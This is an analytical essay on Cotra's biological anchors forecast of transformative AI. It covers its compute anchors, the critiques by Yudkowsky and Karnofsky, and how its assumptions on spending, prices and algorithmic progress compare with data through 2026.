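Cotra kept 10⁴¹ FLOP as the median for the evolution anchor, although she expected researchers to do better than natural selection. Evolution used far larger populations than it needed, and luck often decided which animals survived. If evolution took 10⁴¹ FLOP, AlphaStar's whole training run amounts to a hundredth of a second of evolution. AlphaStar should then have been no cleverer than the first animals with neurons if researchers were no more efficient than evolution.

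The lifetime and evolution calculations differ by 17 orders of magnitude before any adjustment, while Carlsmith's range for the human brain's speed covers only four. The choice of what to count as training therefore affects the forecast far more than a more accurate measurement of the brain would.

### From the brain's speed to parameters and data

For the three neural network anchors, Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run, ten times Carlsmith's figure for the brain. She added the factor of ten because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. The figure is for a model working at a human pace. For a language model, for example, processing three or four words counts as one "subjective second", however fast its chips are.

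Cotra then derived the number of parameters:

1. In the usual kinds of network, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP every time the network runs.
2. To match human reading speeds and reaction times, the network would have to run 0.1 to 10 times per second.
3. Each parameter therefore accounts for 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP/s, and a model that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s has between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters.
4. She expected researchers to keep the number of parameters low, because fewer parameters need less data, and chose about 30 FLOP/s per parameter. That gives 10¹⁶ ÷ 30, or about 300 trillion parameters.

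Cotra assumed that the number of training examples a model needs grows with its parameter count raised to the power 0.8, so a model ten times as large needs about 6.3 times as many. She chose 0.8 as a compromise between theory, which suggested an exponent of 1, and OpenAI's measurements on language models, which suggested 0.74 or less. A comment on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, her later revision of the forecast, gives the report's median estimate as 22 trillion examples.

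An example may be much longer than a second. Cotra called its length the "effective horizon", meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. For predicting the next word, a second is enough. For running a company, it might take years. Training compute is then

FLOP per subjective second × seconds per example × number of examples.

With a horizon of 32 seconds, the middle of her short range, this comes to

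10¹⁶ × 32 × 2.2 × 10¹³ ≈ 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP,

which is close to her median of 10³¹ for the short-horizon anchor. Her medians for longer horizons are several times higher than the same multiplication gives, probably because she combined whole probability distributions instead of single values.

### Seconds or years per example

Cotra considered the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and split it into three ranges. The short range runs from 1 second to 17 minutes, the medium range from 17 minutes to about 12 days, and the long range from about 12 days to 32 years.

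She argued for long horizons on the grounds that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Ordinary training methods were far less efficient and had not improved dramatically in decades, so researchers might have to train a model to be good at learning, much as evolution selected animals that learned well. Each test of an animal's ability to learn took about a generation, so by analogy one training example might have to last months or years.

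Shorter examples might also be enough, for several reasons. People can judge whether an action is likely to pay off without waiting for the result, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework. A long argument consists of short steps, which a model could learn separately. Some skills carry over from short tasks to long ones. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's system learned to play it well with a horizon of about 2 minutes.

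A training run would probably mix short and long examples, and their average length depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's illustrations, a fixed share of the examples goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of what remains goes to tasks of the next length, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80 per cent, but 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long, if it is 20 per cent. Nobody in 2020 had data that could distinguish these cases.

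### How this differs from counting synapses

The 300 trillion parameters in Cotra's model look roughly equal in number to the brain's synapses. Cotra remarked that the figure was slightly smaller than the brain's synapse count, although it is about twice the 150 trillion synapses measured in the neocortex.

The agreement between Cotra's parameter estimate and the brain's synapse count is weak support for one parameter per synapse, because she partly built it in. Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing speed was based mainly on synapses and spikes. Cotra chose her range of network runs per second partly because a synapse receives 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. Dividing the brain's speed by a rate based on spikes largely cancels out the spikes, leaving a result not far from the number of synapses.

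Still, Cotra used the number differently from Huang or Cerebras. In her model, the parameter count only determines how much data the network needs. The date depends on when someone can pay for the training, not on when a network reaches 300 trillion parameters.

Cotra kept several assumptions from the simpler forecasts. She still assumed that a model that roughly matched the brain would be capable enough once trained, but she compared the two by computing speed (FLOP/s) instead of by parameters and synapses. She also assumed that the ratio of computing to parameters would stay as it was in 2020, and that the rule for data would hold for models 1,700 times the size of GPT-3.

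An error in the estimate of the brain's speed also matters more in her model than in a simple comparison, because it affects the training compute twice. If the brain is ten times faster than she thought, the AI model takes ten times as much compute to run and needs 6.3 times as many training examples, so training takes 63 times as much compute. With her growth rates for prices, spending and algorithms, that delays a date in the 2030s by about four years. Once spending and algorithms have reached their limits, the same error delays the date by more than thirteen years.

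### The genome and the weights

The genome anchor uses the same formula with far fewer parameters. Evolution did not adjust each synapse. It adjusted genomes, and a human genome contains only about 750 megabytes of information. Cotra therefore gave the model 750 million parameters, one for each byte, and kept the running speed of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. She assumed horizons of 1 to 32 years, because evolution had to wait for whole lives. With roughly one example per parameter and an average horizon of five years, the training compute is

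10¹⁶ × 1.6 × 10⁸ × 7.5 × 10⁸ ≈ 10³³ FLOP.

Her own median was 3 × 10³³.

She doubted that researchers could soon design such a model, since each parameter would have to do millions of operations at a time, compared with 1 to 100 in ordinary networks. She also tested the idea on a smaller problem, training a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person and is somewhat less powerful than a mouse's brain. This would cost about $200 million by the neural network formula, which explained why nobody had done it. The genome formula put the cost between $2 million and $3 million, and somebody probably would have done it for that. A commenter on the draft made a more basic objection, that adults know a great deal that is not in their genes. On this view, the genome corresponds to a network's design and training method, and the synapses to its parameters.

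The table lists the anchors from lowest to highest. Each weight is the probability that the anchor correctly describes the minimum compute needed.

| Anchor | Main assumption | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain's computing over 32 years, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes per example | 10³¹ | 20% |
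| Genome | 750 million parameters, 1 to 32 years per example | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years per example | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | the computing of all animal brains | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | more than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

Some summaries of the report differ from it. Epoch AI, for example, swaps the weights of the short and long horizons, giving them 15 and 20 per cent instead of 20 and 15.

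Cotra treated the long-horizon anchor as a cautious default, and thought there was an 80 per cent chance that it or something needing less compute would work. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she expected researchers to find at least some of the available shortcuts, and she acknowledged that these views were judgements.

### When someone could pay for it

Cotra's main evidence on algorithmic progress was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes from her report. They retrained image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 and found that the compute needed to match the 2012 classifier AlexNet had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, with a halving every two to three and a half years. She reasoned that researchers had worked directly on image classification, but nobody could yet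 measure progress on a transformative model, so improvements would have to come indirectly. She also capped the total improvement at between 100-fold and 100,000-fold, depending on the anchor.

According to Epoch AI, Ajeya Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years and to level off after falling by a factor of about a million. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending to double every two years after that until it reached 1 per cent of the largest economy's annual output. She based that limit on projects such as the Manhattan Project.

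These inputs determine when each anchor's training run becomes affordable. A dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025, so a billion-dollar run in 2025 has 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In 2044 a dollar buys nearly 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and 1 per cent of American output is about $430 billion, enough for 3.3 × 10³¹ FLOP. By then, algorithmic progress has lowered the medium-horizon requirement a thousandfold, from 3 × 10³⁴ to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, which that budget just covers.

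| Anchor | Compute needed halves every | Limit on improvement | Median becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100-fold | 2028 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 3 years | 100-fold | 2036 |
| Genome | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 2043 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 2044 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 2063 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000-fold | 2078 |

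The dates are a little early because this calculation lets each trend continue at its full rate until it reaches its limit, whereas Cotra assumed the trends would slow gradually. Even so, they show how strongly growth in spending affects the forecast. The medium-horizon anchor needs 3,000 times as much compute as the short-horizon anchor but arrives only eight years later, while spending is still rising fast. The long-horizon anchor needs another 3,000 times as much and arrives nineteen years after that.

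### The forecast and its revision

Cotra combined the anchors into one distribution, whose median year was 2052. She rounded this to 2050, partly to avoid suggesting too much precision. She also thought the model overstated the chances in the near future, when problems other than compute could cause delays, and understated them later, when researchers would have had time to find cheaper methods.

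| Transformative AI by | Cotra, 2020 | Cotra, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 15% |
| 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| 2040 | | 50% |
| 2050 | about 50% | 60% |
| 2100 | 78% | |

The forecast probability for 2100 was close to the model's maximum of 90 per cent. Cotra gave a 10 per cent chance that the evolution anchor was too low, and assumed that in that case transformative AI would not arrive this century.

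She also produced an aggressive version with a median of 2040 and a conservative version with a median of 2080, and regarded these as the limits of what was plausible. The aggressive version gave the lifetime and short-horizon anchors a combined weight of 50 per cent instead of 25. She shared the draft in *Draft report on AI timelines*, where she described the numbers as "very much in flux" and said she had concentrated on the structure.

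Cotra later wrote that the 2050 median was close to her overall view at the time. In August 2022 she moved her median to 2040, which was at the edge of what she had considered plausible in 2020. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave three main reasons: she had lowered the bar for what would count as transformative, she had come to think training on short examples might be enough, and AI had progressed surprisingly fast.

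The second change has a large effect in her model, since moving from the medium to the short horizon cuts the median requirement 3,000-fold. None of the three changes was a new finding about the brain, and her estimate of the brain's computing speed could have stayed the same while the forecast moved by ten years.

### Bounds instead of a date

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, was the method's best-known defender. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, he called it the forecast he found most informative. Yet in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, on the same blog, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. He valued the method because it sets limits on when transformative AI will arrive, even though it cannot give an exact date.

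The upper limit is the more convincing one. Training a single enormous model with known methods is a wasteful way to build AI, so if it would work by some date, a cleverer method should work sooner. On Cotra's figures for prices and spending, someone could afford the medium-horizon anchor by 2067 even if algorithms did not improve at all. With the algorithmic progress she assumed, someone could afford to match the computation of all of evolution before 2080. Anyone confident that transformative AI will not arrive this century therefore has to defend an assumption that is possible but not an obvious default, for example that computing will stop getting cheaper, that nobody will spend that much, or that decades of research will leave AI training less efficient than natural selection.

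The lower limit is much weaker. A human brain becomes capable after learning with about 10²⁴ FLOP, an amount of computation that companies could already afford in 2020. The main reason to expect a later date was that nobody had yet achieved this with AI, which is weak evidence about the next ten years.

Cotra offered a rough check on both limits. If her estimates of the compute needed were ten orders of magnitude too low, the AI models of 2020 should have been far less capable than a fruit fly, and if the estimates were too high by the same factor, those models should have been as capable as primates. Neither seemed true. The check is about as reliable as other comparisons between networks and animals, so it can detect an error of ten orders of magnitude but probably not one of three.

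### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the risks of advanced AI, attacked the whole approach in December 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. According to Scott Alexander's blog, the rebuttal is a fictional dialogue in which Yudkowsky argues with other forecasters, including a character who speaks for Open Philanthropy.

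Yudkowsky's central argument was that the amount of computing in a brain, or in evolution, does not cause AI to arrive. Brains and computers use resources so differently that a figure for one is a poor guide to the other. For example, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He expected that if AI arrived around 2040, its makers would use methods that nobody knew in 2020, so the amount of computing that 2020 methods would need was irrelevant. If it arrived by 2025, its makers might use methods known in 2020, but then Cotra's median would be wrong.

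Alexander's review, *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), illustrates the problem with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict space travel. The scientist notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that ships will too once they are as big as the Moon. Alexander also offers a possible answer, that new methods are just algorithmic progress, which Cotra had already included. In the analogy, people could, absurdly, climb to space on a ship tall enough to reach it, and every better design is a more efficient way to do the same thing.

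This answer works only if the allowance for progress is large enough. Cotra capped the improvement for the medium-horizon anchor at a factor of 1,000, and a change as large as the one from ships to rockets could easily exceed that.

Karnofsky replied that most of Yudkowsky's criticism targeted assumptions the report did not make. Cotra did not claim that AI developers would follow the route she modeled, and she distinguished the date when someone could afford the compute from her overall forecast. A commenter on the forum LessWrong questioned whether the development of AI was unconnected to that of brains. AI researchers know about brains, and deep learning began partly as an attempt to imitate them, so it would not be surprising if deep learning needed resources on a similar scale.

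Karnofsky's reply is the stronger one if he gives up the precise date. If developers find a better method, AI arrives earlier than the model predicts, and the upper limit still holds. That limit would fail if no affordable amount of training with known methods could produce transformative AI, but Yudkowsky's argument gives no particular reason to believe that. The objection does seriously weaken the median forecast of 2050, which depends on where the true training requirement falls between the computation of one human lifetime and that of all evolution. We can't determine this from biology.

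Yudkowsky also argued from history. In a passage that Alexander quotes, the character representing Open Philanthropy points out that the same method would have given a date around 2050 in earlier years too. Yudkowsky answers that such forecasts have never worked, and that someone will publish another one "showing that AGI is 30 years away" two years before the end of the world. Published forecasts fit this 30-year pattern only loosely. Turing allowed about fifty years in 1950, Moravec ten in 1978 and Legg seventeen in 2011. But none of the forecasters who relied on the brain's size had yet been proved right about when human-level AI would arrive.

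A more practical weakness was that people could get very different dates out of the model. Rohin Shah entered his own estimates and got a median of about 2055. Kokotajlo recalls setting each input to what he thought was right and getting about 2030. A critic later asked him why, if the method could give 2030 as easily as 2050, forecasters did not admit that their intuition came first. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. Some of the inputs behind the 25-year difference, such as the horizon, remained matters of judgement, but others, such as the price of computing, training budgets and the pace of algorithmic progress, were predictions that could be checked within a few years.

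## How the biological anchors model compares with the data since 2020

Cotra's forecast of how much computation developers could afford was fairly accurate, but algorithms have improved much faster than she assumed. The biological part of her model is still mostly untested. No large economy is growing at anything near the 30 per cent a year that she associated with transformative AI, so nobody knows how much training such AI requires. Her median forecast of 2050 could still prove right, although many forecasters now expect an earlier date.

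### Spending, prices and the length of training runs

Cotra expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion and use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By Epoch AI's estimate, the largest known run is Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The model was released in July 2025. Cotra's compute forecast was close, considering that training runs had grown more than a thousandfold since GPT-3.

The growth rates behind the forecast were close too. At Cotra's 2020 price for computing, GPT-3's training cost about $3 million, so costs had to grow 3.2-fold a year to reach $1 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the actual growth at 3.5-fold. Cotra expected a dollar to buy 1.32 times as much computing each year, and Epoch AI finds 1.49 times since 2023. Over that period, computing per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's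 two figures multiply to 5.2-fold annual growth in training compute, close to the fivefold growth it measures directly.

In February 2026, Scott Alexander scored the model on Astral Codex Ten and named the length of training runs as another factor that Cotra ignored. Training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. In an analysis of growth since 2018, Epoch AI found that each year chips became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many, and runs lasted 1.53 times as long.

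But a developer who rents the same chips for twice as long pays twice as much, so Cotra's forecast of a run's total cost already included its length. Counting length again would give growth of more than sevenfold a year, well above what Epoch AI measures. Length matters more for the next few years, because Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. After that, they would need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

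Cotra also expected growth in spending to slow sharply after 2025, to 1.4 times a year, but the evidence is mixed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they do not show how much the largest training run cost. Grok 4 was still the largest disclosed training run a year after its release, and OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. If the fivefold trend nevertheless continues to 2030, the largest run that year will be more than a hundred times what Cotra forecast.

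### How a study of image classifiers set the pace

Cotra spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other input, as she said in a passage that Alexander quotes. Her main source, Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, covered only six models, and its halving time of 16 months means an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. Hernandez and Brown also noted that software for a standard class of optimisation problems had doubled in speed every 13 months for two decades. Paul Christiano recalled an older study of six fields as showing similar or slightly slower progress.

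Cotra then slowed the rate to between 1.2 and 1.4 times a year, which Alexander summarises as 30 per cent. The figure from Epoch AI that he sets against it is 200 per cent, or a threefold improvement every year. The difference compounds quickly:

| Yearly improvement | Source | Total after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Cotra's assumption, as Alexander summarises it | 4-fold |
| 1.7 times | Hernandez and Brown, unadjusted | 14-fold |
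| 3 times | Epoch AI's estimate | 243-fold |

Cotra's figure would have been 17 times too low by 2025 even if she had used the study's rate unchanged. Her adjustment to that rate lowered the figure by a further factor of about 4.

The study misled Cotra because it measured how much computing power researchers needed to match an accuracy first reached in 2012. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones. Work on the most capable models is a hard task.

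She slowed the rate because she expected improvements to reach a transformative model only indirectly, which was a sensible reason in 2020. Developers have since put enormous effort into general-purpose language models, which made progress more direct than she expected.

### How fast algorithms improve

Epoch AI's threefold figure is uncertain. It comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed for a given performance in language models halves about every eight months, according to MIT CSAIL. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, compares this with two other estimates, which imply halving times of 6 and 7.5 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress at 16 to 60 times a year from 2023 to 2025. This estimate is based on the models that reached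 each level of ability with the least compute so far, and it includes gains from post-training.

Ho has since raised his estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, his best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

The range is wide because developers rarely disclose how much compute they use, and almost never how much goes into post-training. With few data points, a trend line can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall by a factor of more than 200 million a year.

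A direct comparison of two models gives a more believable figure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions. From this, Ho estimates progress of 2 to 5 times a year. Even the low end is faster than Cotra's highest rate, so her rates were clearly too low, though nobody can say by how much.

It is also unclear how much of this progress comes from better algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues start from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and found that these accounted for less than a factor of 10. Other innovations described in the literature accounted for less than another factor of 10, leaving a factor of at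 least 220 unexplained.

Much of the remaining gain seems to appear only in large models. In an experiment by Gundlach and colleagues that Ho describes, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, when both were trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP. With 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, it was 26 times as efficient. Extending that trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, but that much compute is five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments.

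Ho thinks that better training data, including data generated by other models, also explains much of the progress. For example, DistilBERT is a smaller version of the language model BERT, trained on BERT's outputs. It kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance and took 3 per cent as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself.

These findings make Cotra's model hard to correct. She treated spending and algorithmic progress as separate trends and multiplied them. If some innovations pay off only in larger training runs, growth in spending caused part of the measured algorithmic progress. That part would slow when spending growth does, so a threefold rate measured while spending grew rapidly cannot safely be extended into the 2040s.

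### What the growth rate does to the date

Effective compute combines the two trends. It is a run's training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. If it grows at a steady rate, the time needed to cross a gap is

years = orders of magnitude ÷ log₁₀ (growth per year).

Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. For a gap of ten orders of magnitude, that gives

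10 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 18 years,

10 ÷ log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 9.7 years.

Counting from 2020, the slower rate reaches the target in 2038 and the faster one in late 2029.

Alexander's figure of 3.6 a year for the forecasts is probably too high. He gives the same number for Epoch AI's estimate of growth in physical compute alone, before any algorithmic progress, so he may have mixed the two up. For the years after 2025, Cotra assumes yearly factors of 1.41 for spending, 1.32 for prices and at most 1.41 for algorithms, which multiply to about 2.6. At that rate, growth of ten orders of magnitude takes 24 years.

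The simple division also leaves out Cotra's limit on algorithmic progress, which was 1,000-fold for the medium-horizon anchor. Algorithms reach this limit in 2040 at her assumed rate, or in 2026 if they improve threefold every year. But in either case, on her figures for prices and spending, nobody can afford the remaining 3 × 10³¹ FLOP until 2044.

| Changes to Cotra's inputs | Medium-horizon median becomes affordable |
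|---|---|
| None | 2044 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year, with her limit | 2044 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year, without a limit | 2032 |
| The same, and physical compute keeps growing fivefold a year after 2025 | about 2030 |

Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress therefore doesn't change the date for this anchor unless the limit on total progress is also removed. In Cotra's full model the date would move a little, because progress slows gradually as it approaches the limit. To reach the anchor in 2032, algorithms would have to improve by a factor of more than 500,000 from 2020, and the rate of progress so far doesn't settle whether they can. The total gain by 2025 was about a quarter of the limit if algorithms improved threefold a year, but a hundred times the limit if they improved tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess.

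### Which anchors models have passed

In physical compute, models have passed only the simplest version of the lifetime anchor, the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs in 32 years. Google's PaLM passed it in April 2022 with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised the 10²⁴ estimate a thousandfold, to 10²⁷ FLOP, and her final median was 10²⁸. Grok 4's training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is half of the raised estimate and a twentieth of the final median.

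But Cotra stated her anchors in terms of 2020 algorithms, so a fair comparison has to credit Grok 4 with five years of algorithmic progress. The result depends mostly on the assumed rate of that progress.

| Yearly algorithmic progress | Grok 4's effective compute, in 2020 FLOP | Anchor medians passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10²⁶ | none |
| 2-fold | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | lifetime |
| 3-fold | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | lifetime |
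| 10-fold | 5 × 10³¹ | lifetime, short horizon |
| 50-fold | 1.6 × 10³⁵ | lifetime, short horizon, genome, medium horizon |

Models have very probably passed the lifetime anchor's median and may have passed the short-horizon anchor's. Ho's range of 2 to 50 is too wide to show whether they have also passed the medium-horizon anchor. The conversion also assumes that efficiency gains on language tests carry over fully to a transformative model, which Cotra doubted.

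Training runs have passed the lifetime anchor without producing transformative AI, so a human lifetime's worth of computation is not enough with the methods developers have used. Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed could still be right, because a brain may learn more from each operation. The lifetime anchor could also still be right, since half of its probability lies above the median, and the result does not show which of the higher anchors is right.

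Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5 per cent weight. Dropping it and scaling up the rest raises the medium-horizon anchor's weight from 30 per cent to about 32. If the short-horizon anchor also fails, that weight rises to 40 per cent. These changes move the forecast later, partly offsetting the effect of faster algorithms.

Alexander also tests the horizons against measurements by METR, an organisation that rates tasks by how long they take human experts. By early 2026, AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. Alexander concludes that the horizon cannot be seconds, because AI has passed that point without becoming transformative. He thinks a horizon of years is probably unnecessary, because people can usually divide long projects into shorter tasks.

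The first conclusion confuses METR's measure, which is how long a task a trained model can complete, with Cotra's horizon, which is how much experience each training example requires. Language models train mostly by predicting the next token, which a person can read in a fraction of a second, and they can then do jobs that take people hours. If anything, this supports her short-horizon anchor, because it shows that training on short examples can carry over to long tasks. The evidence is suggestive at best, because post-training uses longer examples and developers do not publish the average length across a whole training run.

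### Davidson's model and its recalculation

In 2023, Open Philanthropy published Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model, which keeps the idea of effective compute and adds feedback from automation. Once AI can do some of the research on chips and algorithms, both improve faster, which lets AI do more of the research.

Davidson divided the world's work into tasks and estimated how much effective compute AI would need to do a given share of them. In his central case, going from 1 to 20 per cent of tasks takes a 100-fold increase in effective compute, and going from 20 to 100 per cent takes a further 10,000-fold increase. He assumed that full automation requires 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. With these settings, the model gave a date of about 2040, or 2043 in Alexander's account.

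In 2025 John Crox updated the model with Epoch AI's data in a post on the forum LessWrong, which Alexander calls a report card. Crox wrote that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year and that Davidson's model had assumed 2.5-fold. Alexander puts the observed growth at 10.7-fold and the assumed growth at 3.6-fold. The two observed rates are close because both combine threefold algorithmic progress with growth in physical compute, which Crox puts at about fourfold and Alexander at 3.6-fold. Crox's figure for the original assumption is better, because the spending and software settings in Davidson's interactive model multiply to about 2.4, and slowly improving chips account for the difference from 2.5.

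Alexander says that putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model moves the date to 2030. But Crox made two changes, and the growth rates alone did not move it that far:

| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| With Epoch AI's growth rates | late 2034 |
| With a lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| With both changes | late 2028 |

The 2030 date is roughly the average of Crox's three scenarios, which build on both changes and give dates of 2026, 2027 to 2028, and 2035.

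The second change cut the requirement 5,000-fold, from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Crox judged that AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5 per cent of the tasks in AI research and estimated their effective compute at 10²⁷ FLOP. He then used Davidson's gaps to work out how much more effective compute they would need to do everything. He called this the more debatable of the two changes, and the 2.5 per cent figure is hard to verify. The new requirement is also no longer a biological estimate, because it starts from what AI systems can do instead of from the brain.

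The recalculation supports the original method less than Alexander suggests, because faster growth explains about half of the shift and the rest comes from replacing the biological requirement. Agreement with today's expectations is not an independent test either, because forecasters base those expectations on the same data. Crox's fastest scenario, full automation by the end of 2026, is about to fail.

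### From brain size to task length

GATE, Epoch AI's 2025 economic model, still bases its compute requirement on the brain and adds feedback from automation. Its median settings give a date of 2034, according to the AI Futures Project.

In its own model of December 2025, the AI Futures Project stopped using the brain to set the requirement. Its authors argue that measurements of AI's abilities are now better evidence. The model has several steps:

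1. It extends the trend in METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete.
2. The user guesses how long that task must be before AI can replace a company's whole coding staff. This sets the effective compute required.
3. The model adjusts the trend, because growth in computing and staff may slow, AI may speed up research, and each doubling of task length may become easier than the last.
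4. After coding is automated, the model estimates how quickly AI improves at "research taste", which means choosing and interpreting experiments. That determines how fast AI takes over the rest of AI research.

The guess in step 2 is no more certain than an estimate of the brain, but an error in it matters less. Alexander reports that the team thought tasks of several weeks to several months would be enough. In the comments on his article, he said AI could currently handle tasks of about six hours, and that this length was doubling every five months. At that pace, AI would reach tasks of one working month in about two years, and a tenfold error in the guess would shift the date by about 17 months. A tenfold error in the brain's speed shifted Cotra's dates by four to more than thirteen years. This advantage depends on the trend continuing, and the trend is only a few years old.

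The model's median for fully automated coding was about 2032, roughly three to five years later than in the team's previous model. Most of this change came from a new way of modeling how AI speeds up research, and less from new evidence. Eli Lifland, a co-author, set his own median at mid-2032 and his 90th percentile at 2085, allowing for the possibility that current trends would fail. In January 2026 the project clarified how its forecasts had changed.

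Ho's February 2026 guide revised parts of these models. He argues that earlier studies of automated AI research relied on a threefold rate of software progress, which makes rapid feedback look less likely than his tenfold rate would. But if many innovations help only in larger training runs, automated researchers would need more computing power as well as more ideas. On balance, he became more sceptical of runaway progress from software alone.

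In a July report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Phil Trammell points out that millions of virtual researchers would still have to divide up their work and combine the results, which the models had no parameter for. The page also gives some evidence that AI is already speeding up programming. Among people working on OpenAI's Codex software, the share of working days on which they merged code that took very high effort rose from about 2 to about 8 per cent in a year. However, this evidence comes from a single project, and writing code is only one part of AI research.

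Cotra, who now works at METR, has also continued to underestimate AI progress. In January 2026 she published forecasts for the coming year. By 5 March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), those for software engineering already seemed "much too conservative". This time she had forecast abilities directly, without any estimate of the brain, so better anchors alone would not have prevented the error.

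### One bad input or a bad method

Alexander credits Cotra's report with correctly predicting that more computing would keep making AI better and that progress would be smooth enough to measure. He thinks that correcting only her estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought her forecast close to today's expectations. He also notes that her extreme anchors roughly cancel out, so using only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, gives nearly the same date as using them all.

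A writer replying on LessWrong argued that this cancelling is a weakness. Rough estimates work when each step is off by a modest factor and the errors are independent. With five steps, each off by a factor of two, the total error is typically less than a factor of five. But if one step has no connection to the thing being estimated, the other steps cannot correct the result. The writer considered the evolution anchor such a case, because an engineer can learn nothing about training AI from the computation in billions of years of worms. A sensible middle value is then not reassuring, since the same process produced the absurd ones.

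The reply is right that a much higher anchor and a much lower one can cancel out without correcting an error in the middle one. But Cotra was averaging over different views about what AI training resembles, which is a reasonable way to express uncertainty. Karnofsky's use of the evolution anchor as an upper limit is also still valid, because an upper limit can be far above the true value.

The blogger nostalgebraist had identified the weak point years earlier. He argued that Cotra's elaborate model depended mainly on Moore's law, the long-term growth in the number of transistors on a chip. He also mentioned briefly that her figure for algorithmic progress was based on a single paper about image classifiers. Alexander thinks nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but right that the result depended on one or two inputs.

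Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had two more years of data when he made the related criticism that Cotra's model expressed too little uncertainty, because she gave single values for the price of computing and the rate of algorithmic progress. This is probably the most useful criticism, because she could have acted on it in 2020. She used a wide distribution for the compute required, which biology did little to narrow, but a single rate of algorithmic progress for each anchor, though she admitted she had barely studied the subject. A range that included threefold progress, with a higher limit, would have raised her probability of transformative AI by 2030 above 8 per cent.

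A commenter on Alexander's article suspected that social pressure had shaped the result, and that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander answered that Cotra had little choice of rate because the image-classifier paper was nearly the only study available. The commenter pointed out that her 2022 revision reached an earlier date mostly through other changes. The revision shows that she could have changed the date in other ways, but it is not evidence that she chose her inputs to produce a particular date.

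### Whether reasoning models were a new paradigm

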